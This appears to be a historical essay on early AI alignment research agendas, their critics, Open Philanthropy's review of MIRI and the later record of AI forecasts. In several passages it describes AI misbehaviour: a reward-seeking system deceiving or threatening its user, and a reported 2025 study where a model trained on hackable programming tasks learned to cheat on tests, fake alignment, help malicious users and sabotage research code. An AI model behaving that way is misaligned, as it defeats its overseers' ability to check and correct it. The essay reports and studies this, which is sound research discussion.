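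Reinforcement learning needs a reward that a computer can calculate, and nobody knew how to turn human wishes into one. Christiano's example was a business run entirely by software, with its profit as the reward. While such businesses are weak, the law can govern them, and their shareholders can keep the profits by controlling the hardware and the reward signal. Very capable ones could outcompete human firms at making cheap goods, but also at influencing governments, extorting and manipulating people. Eventually neither the shareholders nor the police would be able to stop them.

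People could respond by agreeing to keep these systems under tight control. But anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and if the systems were powerful enough, a few defectors could quickly overtake the majority who kept it. Christiano thought humanity would probably cope, but he saw a significant risk that it wouldn't. He expected the risk to be greater if AI advanced surprisingly fast or political relations were tense.

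He put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and 30 years of research had shown that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power could do surprisingly well compared with methods based on understanding how to think. He also thought that someone in 1990, if forced to write down a concrete way that AGI might work, could easily have given 10–20% of their probability to the same group of methods. This claim is weak evidence of foreseeability because he made it after neural networks had begun to succeed, and hindsight bias distorts this sort of estimate.

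If prosaic AGI was possible, Christiano saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, or by 2026 to 2036. He guessed that an hour of alignment research was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years, because research has diminishing returns and other people would have done more of it by the time a later AI arrived. With that weighting, even a 10% chance of early arrival contributes slightly more to the expected value of an hour's work (0.1 × 10 = 1) than the 90% chance of later arrival (0.9 × 1 = 0.9).

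Finally, Christiano argued that researchers could start at once. He expected the builders of prosaic AGI to learn which network designs and training tricks worked best, but he thought existing ideas for alignment hardly depended on such details. Even if those ideas depended completely on the design, waiting to learn it would have a limited benefit. Suppose the most likely design has probability p. An hour spent on that design now has its full value with probability p and no value otherwise, so knowing the right design in advance would make the hour at most 1/p times as valuable, or four times if p is 25%.

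This is reassuring only if p is fairly large, so people must already be able to name the eventual design as a serious candidate. It is also an average, and the work may be worth very little if the guess is wrong, so a group of researchers would do better to divide the candidates among themselves.

### Could anyone align such a system?

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, believed that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. As Christiano described their view, the most likely way to build an aligned AI was to first understand intelligence much more deeply, and people would be in serious trouble if AGI arrived before then.

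He replied that calling a problem insoluble is a claim about every possible solution, including those nobody has thought of, and that no argument he had seen was nearly rigorous enough to support such a claim. He added that if the problem was insoluble, strong evidence of this would be extremely valuable, because it would show that nobody could quickly catch up on alignment after building AGI, and it might persuade AI researchers to build something else or to coordinate.

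Jessica Taylor, the MIRI researcher whose name comes first on the second 2016 agenda, wrote a careful account of the disagreement. The two sides agreed that a highly intelligent machine could have silly goals, and that almost any goal would give a capable machine reasons to gather resources and deceive its operators. They also agreed that maximizing a sensible-looking objective usually produces something bizarre, and that patching one such failure tends to lead to another.

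MIRI's researchers wanted to replace confusion with understanding. Engineers who train a neural network to predict mathematical results may get good predictions, but they won't learn how a machine should reason about mathematics it hasn't had time to work out, because nobody can read the answer inside the network. Taylor contrasted this with minimax, the classic procedure for games such as chess, which chooses the move that leaves the player best off if the opponent replies as well as possible. A person can understand why a program using minimax moves as it does. Without a comparable explanation for a general AI, MIRI's researchers found it hard to see why anyone should believe it was aligned. Soares confirmed to Taylor that the reasons she listed were close to his own main ones.

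Christiano suspected that good reasoning might be as messy as biology, with no tidy theory to find. The success of deep learning suggested this too. Safety researchers were also few and unlikely to invent a better kind of AI than everyone else, so they needed a way to align whatever kind others built. He thought technical problems usually turn out to be either solvable or impossible for a reason one can state, and either result would be useful.

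Taylor leaned towards Christiano's approach but noticed that finding one good AI design may be far easier than finding a way to align any design that somebody comes up with. Christiano's project was therefore hard to complete for the same reason that MIRI's pessimism was hard to prove. Wei Dai, replying to Taylor, doubted that the search would ever end in a clean impossibility result. He thought that efficient aligned systems almost certainly could exist, but would take much more time and money to build than unaligned ones, for many messy reasons.

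The dispute had changed little by August 2019. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano said that MIRI's researchers thought aligning prosaic AI was probably impossible and considered its difficulty already known, whereas he wasn't yet convinced it was hard. He gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers could solve the problem on paper in advance, though he warned that all his numbers were made up.

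Christiano also answered two common arguments for pessimism. The first is that good goals are a tiny fraction of possible goals. He replied that programs that can do your taxes are also a tiny fraction of possible programs, and programmers find them. The second is that evolution selected humans for having descendants and produced creatures who mostly want other things. He thought that if people tried, they could breed animals somewhat smarter than humans that were also friendly and docile. The tax example is the weaker reply, because anyone can check a tax return, and his opponents' point was that people may not be able to check a very capable machine's motives.

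### What Christiano and Steinhardt had published in 2015

The prosaic AGI essay appeared almost four months after the last of the four agendas, so it can't show that any of them ignored its argument. Earlier writings, from 2015, can show this at least for the two agendas of 2016. By 2015 Christiano was publishing a series of essays called *AI Control*. The Future of Life Institute, which had promoted *Research Priorities*, also funded these essays on his alternative through a grant, according to *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*.

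*Scalable AI control* defines the problem as the gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can serve other values. A control method is scalable if it keeps working, or works better, as AI improves. In the paper's example of a method that isn't scalable, the user presses a button to reward the machine for following instructions. If the machine becomes a world-class party planner, the user can no longer judge its plans, so it learns to produce plans that look good. A machine whose only goal is the reward may also deceive or threaten the user to get it.

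In *Challenges for safe AI from RL*, Christiano examined several problems with a proposal for using reinforcement learning. He found none that was fundamentally fatal, but he still wouldn't have wanted to rely on the proposal. He thought real arguments for its security would be much better than an incomplete list of survivable problems.

In *A possible stance for AI control research*, Christiano argued for working mainly on techniques that people could already foresee, because researchers could run experiments on them and think about them concretely. If powerful AI was decades away, he thought, a larger and better-informed community would redo most of the early work anyway. An awkward objection was that the same advice would once have led people to study the control of expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. Christiano answered that this would have been reasonable, because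 even a 10% chance of such programs growing far beyond human ability would have justified it. He doubted that a ten-year head start on foundational questions would have been worth more.

In these essays, Christiano directly criticises the 2014 agenda. He was less keen on MIRI's programme because it relied so heavily on one long-term vision of how to align sophisticated AI. Most of the researchers he knew who objected to the programme didn't find that vision plausible, and he thought even spectacular success within it wouldn't persuade them. His criticism is useful evidence because he made it at the time, identified the doubtful assumption and proposed other work.

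Christiano, however, considered it "plausible though unlikely" that reinforcement learning would remain a dominant method. He didn't expect the control problem to matter soon, or to matter for systems that used only the most promising techniques of the day. He guessed that no special effort would be needed to deal with the AI progress that actually occurred. He was using current methods as a model for developing safety techniques. The November 2016 essay gave the possibility more weight, but its estimate of "above 10%" is still compatible with "unlikely".

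Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in machine learning, approached AI safety as an ordinary engineering problem. His June 2015 essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* argued that AI deserved at least as much care as a bridge and wasn't getting it. He described learned models as opaque, hard to divide into separate parts, and fragile. He cited an experiment in which a program for picking out names in text was 92% accurate on one set of data and 58% accurate on another that looked similar. He also argued that researchers had few practical ways to predict when a model would cope with a new situation.

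He then argued that there was reason to expect worse trouble from very capable systems, because making a machine more knowledgeable is easier than giving it better values, whatever techniques people use. A machine with a false belief will make wrong predictions and may notice its mistake, but one with the wrong values may never receive any such signal from the world. His proposed research included learning values from human behaviour, which is difficult because people often act badly and are often wrong about what they want.

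The table shows which steps of the 2016 argument appear in these earlier writings.

| Step in the argument of November 2016 | Christiano's *AI Control* essays | Steinhardt, June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing methods might lead to human-level AI | considered, but thought unlikely | not argued |
| A system may optimise a poor substitute for what people want | yes | yes |
| Developers gain by abandoning cautious limits | at most implied | no |
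| Useful research can start now | yes | yes |
| Foreseeable methods should be the main focus | yes | not argued |

### Dissent, or a field correcting itself?

None of this writing could have influenced Soares and Fallenstein when they first published their agenda in December 2014. They also had a decent reason not to build it around the neural networks of the day, which could recognise pictures but couldn't plan or hold a conversation. A year later, one of the people most interested in aligning such networks still thought those systems probably wouldn't be the ones that mattered. The agenda did have a gap, and these sources show that people inside the field noticed it within about a year, but not that it was foreseeable.

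*Research Priorities* is harder to criticise on this point. Its magazine text, which appeared six months after Steinhardt's post, already proposed research on learning values from behaviour and on verifying systems that learn. Steinhardt called both it and the MIRI agenda a big step in the right direction, but didn't fully endorse either. He wanted each to explain why its problems deserved attention, so that others could argue back. Christiano and Soares had commented on his draft, so the discussion he wanted had partly begun.

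By the summer of 2016, two of the critics, Steinhardt and Christiano, had helped write an agenda, *Concrete Problems*. Steinhardt's concern about fragile models became the problem of distributional shift. Christiano's concern about a user who can't evaluate everything a machine does has much in common with the problem of scalable oversight.

MIRI's second agenda also took up Christiano's ideas. Taylor and colleagues required any solution to work for systems much more capable than those of 2016, and cited one of his 2015 essays to explain why. In a 2016 conference talk that MIRI later published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor said it was plausible that future general AI would share many qualities with the machine learning of the time. MIRI also influenced Christiano. In *Scalable AI control*, he credited MIRI with the habit of asking whether a safety method would still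 work with a much better optimiser, and called this habit a great aspect of MIRI's methodology.

Most of the November essay's technical content was already in the agendas, partly because Christiano had helped to put it there, so it is misleading to count the essay as a warning that the field ignored. The essay added the claim that prosaic AGI should be the largest focus of alignment research, whereas MIRI planned to divide its time about equally between its two agendas. A disagreement about priorities is harder to judge, because a researcher could accept every technical point in the essay and still think that half the effort should go to theory.

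Steinhardt's case also helps to explain some of the omissions in *Concrete Problems*. His 2015 post listed transparency among its research topics and warned that a small group could use AI to hijack internet-connected cars and use them as weapons. A year later he co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, which left both transparency and abuse to others. He had already thought about these subjects in some detail, so leaving them out was a decision about what the paper should cover.

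### How the forecast looks in late 2026

Christiano's reasons for taking existing methods seriously have held up well. The most capable AI systems of late 2026 are neural networks, and their developers still train them by adjusting weights to improve a measured score, with far more data and computing power than anyone used in 2016. These systems write software, hold conversations and prove new theorems. It is debatable whether these abilities amount to human-level AI, and Christiano's window runs until 2036.

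He deserves slightly less credit than someone who had predicted it outright, because a forecast of "above 10%" would also have been consistent with the opposite result. He was still cautious in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, where he gave a 5–10% chance that AI would take over most human jobs within 10 years and about 25% within 20.

The essay was less accurate about how people would build such systems. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, a stage called pretraining, and then use human feedback and reinforcement learning. *Prosaic AI alignment* doesn't describe anything like this, although researchers were already discussing the general idea. Christiano himself had noted in *Unsupervised learning and AI control* that many researchers expected methods based on labels and rewards to lose their dominance. He quoted Yann LeCun,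 a pioneer of deep learning, who had written that everyone in the field agreed the future lay in unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labels or rewards, as pretraining on text does.

The difference matters for alignment because the profit-making business in Christiano's example starts with a reward and no information about what its owners would really like, whereas a pretrained model has learned from a great deal of writing about human wishes before anyone rewards it. People can therefore tell the model what they want in ordinary language. Steinhardt's contrast between knowledge and values seems a little too sharp, since text teaches a model plenty about values. The problem remains, however, because a system can know what people want without being disposed to do it, as Bensinger argued in his 2015 reply to Davis.

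Reinforcement learning has also become more important again, especially for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied one of its dangers in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming environments where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also started to do things the training had not rewarded, such as pretending to be aligned, cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage the research project's own code.

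The researchers then applied ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. The model behaved well in similar test chats but kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped. Telling the model during the original training that cheating was acceptable there also helped. The model still learned to cheat, but it didn't develop the other bad behaviour. Because the researchers had supplied the information about cheating, the experiment shows what can happen but not how often it happens in normal development.

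This is close to the kind of evidence Christiano had asked for. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that his views would depend on whether AI systems pretended to be nice despite modest efforts to prevent it, and on how models behaved in situations unlike their training. On the first point, the result is worse than he might have hoped, although the experiment also found remedies that worked. On the second, it suggests that alignment training can fail to carry over from conversation to other kinds of work unless developers deliberately make it broad.

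His claim that research could start at once has held up best. Experiments like this one need no new theory of intelligence, and researchers run them on the kind of system people are worried about. His hope for a scalable method has held up less well. Developers still rely heavily on human judgments of a model's output, the approach he criticised in 2015 with the example of the party planner. Those judgments become less reliable as models become more capable than the people judging them. So far the record looks most like what Wei Dai expected, with no general solution, no proof that one is impossible, and a lot of untidy work for anyone who wants a capable system to be trustworthy too.

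## Did the authors of the agendas engage with their critics?

If the authors of an agenda knew about a criticism and left the subject out anyway, the omission was a decision. If they had never heard of it, the omission may have been an oversight. Public documents can place each group's dealings with a critic on a scale of five steps:

- No trace: no public document connects the group with the criticism.
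- Citation: the group's agenda refers to the critic's work.
- Published reply: somebody in the group answered the critic, and a record of the answer is public.
- Meeting or collaboration: the two sides talked or worked together.
- Change of plan: the group changed what it worked on, and a document links the change to the critic.

The scale measures contact, so a group can rank high on it and still have ignored a critic's main point.

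### What citing Davis and Lawrence changed

In the introduction to *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues cite Davis and Lawrence together to support their complaint that discussion of superintelligence gets too speculative. They then present accidents as practical problems with the machine learning of the time.

Neither critic can have had much influence on the choice of the five problems. Amodei and colleagues say they were inspired by informal writings from 2015 by two of their coauthors, Steinhardt and Christiano. Lawrence posted his review only weeks before *Concrete Problems* came out. His main concern was personal data, but where the paper mentions privacy, it cites two papers on differential privacy (a technique for learning from records without exposing any one person's) and not his review. At most, the critics affected how the paper described its subject, and even that is doubtful,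 because Steinhardt was already treating AI safety as ordinary engineering in June 2015.

The acknowledgements name people who disagreed about a good deal, including Jessica Taylor of MIRI, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, Ian Goodfellow, and three staff members of a charitable funder. Most of those named worked on AI or already took its risks seriously, and the list does not include Davis, Lawrence or Hanson.

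Lawrence had more contact with Bostrom's side. In a note added to his review, he said that the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, had invited him to give a seminar and discuss the issues. In another note, he agreed with Rob Bensinger of MIRI that his definition of intelligence had been sloppy and said he had clarified it.

### Hanson's unanswered question

Hanson wrote his 2014 post hoping somebody would explain where he was going wrong. Neither Bostrom nor MIRI seems to have published a reply. On 5 November Hanson added a note praising much of Bostrom's book but still complaining that it gave no argument for expecting a sudden takeover.

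A reader pointed Hanson to Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which Hanson hadn't seen. He replied that one section clarified Yudkowsky's view by confirming that Yudkowsky expected a better overall design to give one project a huge advantage. Hanson was still unpersuaded, and wrote that he had little idea what Bostrom thought.

MIRI had some excuse for not answering. Yudkowsky had argued with Hanson at length in 2008, and their book also includes a live debate from 2011, so MIRI's researchers could reasonably have felt they had nothing to add. Bostrom's silence is harder to excuse, since the post was about his own book and the earlier debate was with Yudkowsky.

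### Why MIRI took up machine learning

The clearest change of plan came on 4 May 2016, when MIRI (2016) announced that half its team would spend most of at least the next year on alignment for advanced machine learning. Taylor, who wrote the announcement, wrote that progress in deep learning had shown fairly simple methods inspired by neural networks to be powerful and general, so it was worth asking what would happen if similar methods led to human-level AI. She added that the work would make it easier to collaborate with machine learning researchers.

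She did not say that critics had changed MIRI's mind. But she thanked Christiano, who had publicly criticised the 2014 agenda the year before, as well as Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt. Christiano probably influenced what MIRI did with its new programme more than its decision to start one.

MIRI (2016) lists an October 2013 discussion of MIRI's strategy that included both Amodei and Steinhardt. MIRI's leaders therefore had the chance to hear from machine learning researchers more than a year before they published the first agenda, which had very little machine learning in it.

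The change was also smaller than it looks. In August, MIRI (2016) explained that the new programme would mainly concern error tolerance and value learning, both already topics in the 2014 agenda. MIRI had made less progress than it expected on error tolerance in 2015 and had given value learning low priority. Under the new programme, it assigned more people to both topics and used a different method. The programme did not cover personal data, discrimination or competition between developers, so the critics who raised those subjects had no visible effect on it.

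### The review that Open Philanthropy commissioned

The most thorough outside examination of MIRI's work came in 2016 from Open Philanthropy, a funder run jointly by staff from GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy was considering giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but its staff found MIRI's research hard to judge.

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best papers or results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff. All five belonged to the 2014 agenda. Four technical advisers divided four of the papers among themselves, with two advisers reading each paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep the fifth result confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran the funder's work on AI risk, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours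 trying to understand the agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

Most of this research was about logical uncertainty. One reviewer illustrated the problem using the digit of π at position 10¹⁰⁰. Nobody has computed it, so a sensible person gives a probability of about 1/10 that it is a 7, but standard probability theory requires an answer of 0 or 1 because the digit is already fixed. MIRI's paper "Inductive Coherence" described a procedure M(n, f) that estimates the probability of a mathematical statement f, with estimates that converge as n grows.

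In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one professor objected that the procedure's running time is doubly exponential in n. If it took exactly 2^(2ⁿ) steps, n = 5 would need about 4 billion steps and n = 6 about 18 billion billion. Anyone who stopped early would probably have no way to tell how close the estimate was to its final value. The same reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area and called MIRI's researchers smart, but wrote that they had "no real computer science sensibilities".

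An adviser objected that the paper addressed what a system would eventually conclude, whereas safety depends on what it does after thinking for a limited time. The adviser preferred research such as double Q-learning, which corrects a popular reinforcement learning method's systematic overestimates of how good a situation is.

A paper on software that reasons about its own proofs did much better. Its outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One adviser also found it impressive but wasn't excited about it as safety research, because real AI systems would probably not reason by proving theorems.

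Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and, more tentatively, that MIRI's 2014 agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. Its advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Its staff compared MIRI's total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because it was unsure of its verdict and partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem so early.

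The four advisers were Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei, who published *Concrete Problems* the same year. Open Philanthropy had also said it was interested in funding work on that paper's topics. The people who judged MIRI's relevance to AI risk had just proposed an alternative to its agenda. Christiano tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, so simple rivalry doesn't explain the verdict. But the outside reviews can't confirm the advisers' judgment of relevance, because the reviewers' job was to assess novelty, difficulty and technical significance.

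### How MIRI answered

When MIRI announced the grant, it also published its reply, calling the reviews generally negative and the criticisms reasonable. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) responded to the criticisms point by point and agreed with many. He accepted that "Inductive Coherence" lacked natural examples, and that neither it nor a companion paper was compelling alone. He found the papers interesting together because one method respected logical relationships, the other respected statistical patterns, and the simple versions were hard to combine. Attempts to combine them had led to a stronger result, logical induction.

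He defended the slow running time. Existing theories of ideal reasoning can't be computed at all, so he considered a doubly exponential method progress. He agreed that research like double Q-learning was worthwhile but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI.

Soares traced most of the disagreement with the advisers to two beliefs. He thought aligning a very capable system would be much harder without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought basic research could more easily change which kind of advanced AI people built first. Anyone who shared both beliefs would have had good reason to keep working on the 2014 agenda after reading the reviews.

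Before the reviews came in, Soares wrote that there was a 20% chance outside reviewers would rate "Inductive Coherence" good and an 8% chance they would rate its companion paper good. He added that he would be quite surprised if anybody called the companion paper's result incorrect. One reviewer then found several problems in that paper's proofs but suspected they could be repaired, and Taylor published clarifications.

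Because Soares made these predictions beforehand, he can't fairly be accused of making up excuses afterwards, but the predictions don't make the reviews uninformative. MIRI had warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without long conversations, whether or not it had made progress. If a bad review was equally likely either way, it would give the funder no evidence of whether MIRI had made progress, but an organisation could use the same argument to dismiss any bad review. Open Philanthropy sensibly asked for a stronger and more easily evaluated case within two or three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) records that Open Philanthropy renewed its support at $3.75 million over three years.

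### Who reached which step

The table gives the highest step on the scale that each pair reached. Crawford is missing because her essay came out after *Concrete Problems*.

| Group | Critic | Highest step | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Christiano | change of plan | MIRI's announcement of May 2016, with thanks to him |
| MIRI | Hanson, from 2008 | meeting | the debates in the book by Hanson and Yudkowsky |
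| MIRI | Open Philanthropy's reviewers | published reply | comments by Soares, September 2016 |
| MIRI | Davis | published reply | Bensinger's post, February 2015 |
| MIRI | Lawrence | published reply | Lawrence's note about Bensinger's correction |
| MIRI and Bostrom | Hanson's 2014 post | no trace | no known reply |
| Bostrom's institute | Lawrence | meeting | Lawrence's note about the seminar |
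| Amodei and colleagues | Davis and Lawrence | citation | introduction to *Concrete Problems* |
| Amodei and colleagues | Calo | citation | an article of 2011 on robotics, listed under policy |
| Amodei and colleagues | Hanson, Goertzel and Brundage | no trace | reference list of *Concrete Problems* |
| Russell and colleagues | Etzioni | published reply | Dafoe and Russell's answer to his survey, 2016 |

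Christiano is the only critic in the table linked to a change of plan, and he was also a collaborator. Steinhardt similarly criticised the early agendas and then helped write *Concrete Problems*. Critics who did not become collaborators got replies, an invitation or a citation. The difference may partly be because Christiano and Steinhardt proposed research that the groups behind the agendas knew how to do, whereas Lawrence wanted new rules on data and Hanson mainly wanted an argument.

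### The reasons for leaving things out

The writers of the agendas gave or implied four reasons for what they omitted: scope, tractability, the presence of other researchers, and credibility.

Amodei and colleagues most often cite scope as their reason for leaving topics out. They wanted practical problems whose solutions would help with both short-term and long-term risks. Their five topics fit that description, but transparency fits it equally well, because seeing how a model works would help with both a faulty medical program and a far more capable system. They can't have overlooked the subject, since their co-author Olah wrote or co-wrote two of the four works they cite on it. Scope therefore doesn't explain why they left transparency out of their five topics.

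MIRI chose the topics of its 2014 agenda partly for their tractability. That is a reason to start with a problem, but it can draw researchers towards whatever their existing tools can solve. By MIRI's own account, some topics proved more tractable than others, with sizable progress in 2015 on logical uncertainty and world-models but only limited progress on error tolerance. Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted the relevance of the work on logical uncertainty, one of the topics where MIRI had progressed most.

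Judging by the references in *Concrete Problems*, the claim that others were already at work is weakest for abuse. Amodei and colleagues cite six works on fairness, six on security, four each on transparency and policy, and two on privacy, but for abuse they cite only an open letter about autonomous weapons. More than 20,000 people had signed the letter, but it wasn't a research programme and didn't cover the paper's own example of a "smart hacker" program. Amodei and colleagues were more critical of neighbouring fields, noting that neither MIRI nor the engineers who verify aircraft systems had done much with modern machine learning. If they had examined work on abuse in the same way, they would have found very little to rely on.

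MIRI used this reason more carefully. It argued that without MIRI almost nobody would work on the least understood, long-term parts of the problem, and Open Philanthropy agreed that few others had done so for many years. This is a good reason for MIRI to specialise, but it doesn't show that somebody else would deal with everything MIRI left out.

Credibility with machine learning researchers was a concern. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's way of communicating had made some mainstream researchers dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid to be associated with it. MIRI said it wrote its second agenda partly in the hope of encouraging machine learning researchers to work on alignment. Amodei and colleagues' warning about speculation suggests that they also cared how these researchers would react, though they never say that they avoided a subject to protect their reputation.

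A wish to seem credible to machine learning researchers could explain why *Concrete Problems* says so little about systems that deceive their overseers. But it can't explain why the paper leaves out fairness, privacy and security. Those researchers already respected work on these topics, so including them might have made the paper more credible.

MIRI also published a more general defence, in a talk where Taylor described the three technical agendas. She hoped that working from several perspectives would make researchers less likely to miss a key consideration, and that agreement between relatively independent approaches would justify more confidence. Agreement justifies more confidence only to the extent that the approaches are independent, and Christiano contributed to two of the three.

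### What silence can show

Much of the discussion was private. Open Philanthropy's staff had talked informally with MIRI for years, and one of the four advisers did not give permission to publish his reviews. Soares's predictions come from an email that became public only because MIRI attached it to its reply. Lawrence's note is the only record of his seminar in Oxford.

Suppose a critic thinks there is a 50% chance that researchers knew about a warning when they wrote their agenda, and a 30% chance that they would mention it if they knew. If the agenda doesn't mention it, the chance that they knew falls only to 41%, because 0.5 × 0.7/(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 0.41. The 30% is invented, but a low figure is plausible because agendas have limited space and researchers leave out most of what they have read.

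MIRI replied in detail to Davis and to Open Philanthropy's reviewers, so its apparent failure to answer Hanson's post needs explaining. The long earlier debate is a plausible reason. Amodei and colleagues published no comparable replies, so the lack of any reference to Hanson in their paper is very weak evidence about whether they had read him.

An agenda that doesn't mention a problem gives readers no reason for the omission. *Concrete Problems* explicitly sets discrimination aside but doesn't mention competition between developers, so a researcher reading it in 2016 couldn't tell whether its authors had considered the issue. Even if they had discussed it privately and had an excellent reason to leave it out, nobody else could test that reason or take up the problem in their place.

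## How often were the dissenters themselves wrong?

The critics of 2014–2016 made many claims, and some were false, so the people who wrote the agendas couldn't simply do what the critics told them. Later readers often quote the warnings that came true and forget the rest, which can make the critics look wiser now than they did then.

Selective memory can also make sceptics look worse than they were. Dafoe and Russell reminded Etzioni of Lord Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that an eminent sceptic can be badly wrong, but not that sceptics usually are. Lawrence noted in his review of Bostrom that people also put a lot of effort into perpetual motion machines. The sceptics who advised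 against that work were right, but few people remember them.

### What AI can do in late 2026

Most of the critics' forecasts were about how capable AI would become, so scoring them requires a measure of capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The time horizon is usually the task length at which that chance is 50%.

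On METR's original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

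METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than its estimate for any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete each task. This changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizon estimates could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Real work also seems to be harder than test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a horizon of only a few hours on this kind of work. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models also do worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original test tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates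 what AI can do at work.

Models are weaker still at judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, although they had improved over the past year. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These systems therefore don't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers practically every field, including general wisdom.

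### Sixteen forecasts

The table scores forecasts by the critics and by the AAAI fellows who answered Etzioni's survey. Some are barely definite enough to score.

| Forecast | Made | Horizon | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson: software may rival human abilities "in centuries" | 2014 | centuries | open, but far too slow for programming and mathematics |
| Hanson: human-level AI is at least a century away | 2019 | 2119 | open |
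| Brooks: no malevolent AI for a few hundred years | November 2014 | centuries | open |
| Brooks: with great luck, AI with the intentionality of a lizard | November 2014 | 2044 | open, with no agreed test |
| Ng: AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, so worrying now is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars | February 2015 | centuries | open |
| Ng: nobody can work on that problem productively yet | February 2015 | immediate | wrong |
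| Ng: human-level AI needs significantly different algorithms | February 2015 | none given | open |
| Ng: creative computers might take hundreds of years | February 2015 | centuries | wrong for mathematics |
| Goertzel: human-level AI within one or two decades | 2015 | 2025–2035 | open |
| Ng: AI will replace jobs "in the next couple of years" | March 2016 | 2018 | too vague to score |
| AAAI fellows: no superintelligence within 10 years (all 80) | March 2016 | March 2026 | right |
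| AAAI fellows: superintelligence in 10–25 years (6 people) | March 2016 | 2026–2041 | open |
| AAAI fellows: in more than 25 years (54 people) | March 2016 | after March 2041 | open |
| AAAI fellows: never (20 people) | March 2016 | no end | open, and only superintelligence could settle it |
| Lawrence: links between brains and computers long before brain emulation | May 2016 | none given | right about the order |
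| Lawrence: future advances will rely even more on data | May 2016 | none given | largely right |

Ten of the dissenters' sixteen predictions are still open. Of the other six, three were right, two were wrong and one was too vague to score. The record is respectable, but two of the three successes were easy. AI Impacts records that none of the fellows expected superintelligence by March 2026. They included Russell, and Bostrom had never claimed that superintelligence was near, so the result doesn't favour the doubters over the people they were criticising.

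Lawrence's forecast about brains was also a safe one. Paralysed people had moved computer cursors with brain implants in trials a decade before he wrote, and nobody was then, or is now, close to copying a human brain into software. His suggestion that hybrids of brain and computer could become very important within about 30 years is more interesting and remains open. So far the big advances in AI have come from software that is not connected to anyone's brain.

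His forecast about data was bolder and has proved more accurate. Over the following decade, developers trained language models on far more text than earlier systems had used.

The predictions marked "open" have very different prospects. Hanson's 2014 post on Overcoming Bias was about ability averaged over many mental tasks, so success at programming alone can't refute him, but his timescale looks much too long. Ng told Splinter that computers would eventually be creative, though it might take hundreds of years. That guess has already failed in at least one field, mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in 2026, fewer than twelve years after Ng's guess. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The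 same newsletter calls AI remarkably bad at writing, so Ng's guess may hold for longer in fiction.

Some of the open forecasts could soon prove wrong. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of this happening in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

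Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast earlier after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the forecasters are right, the six fellows who chose "10–25 years" will have been much closer than the 74 who chose "more than 25 years" or "never". But an AI might surpass people at AI research without surpassing them at practically everything.

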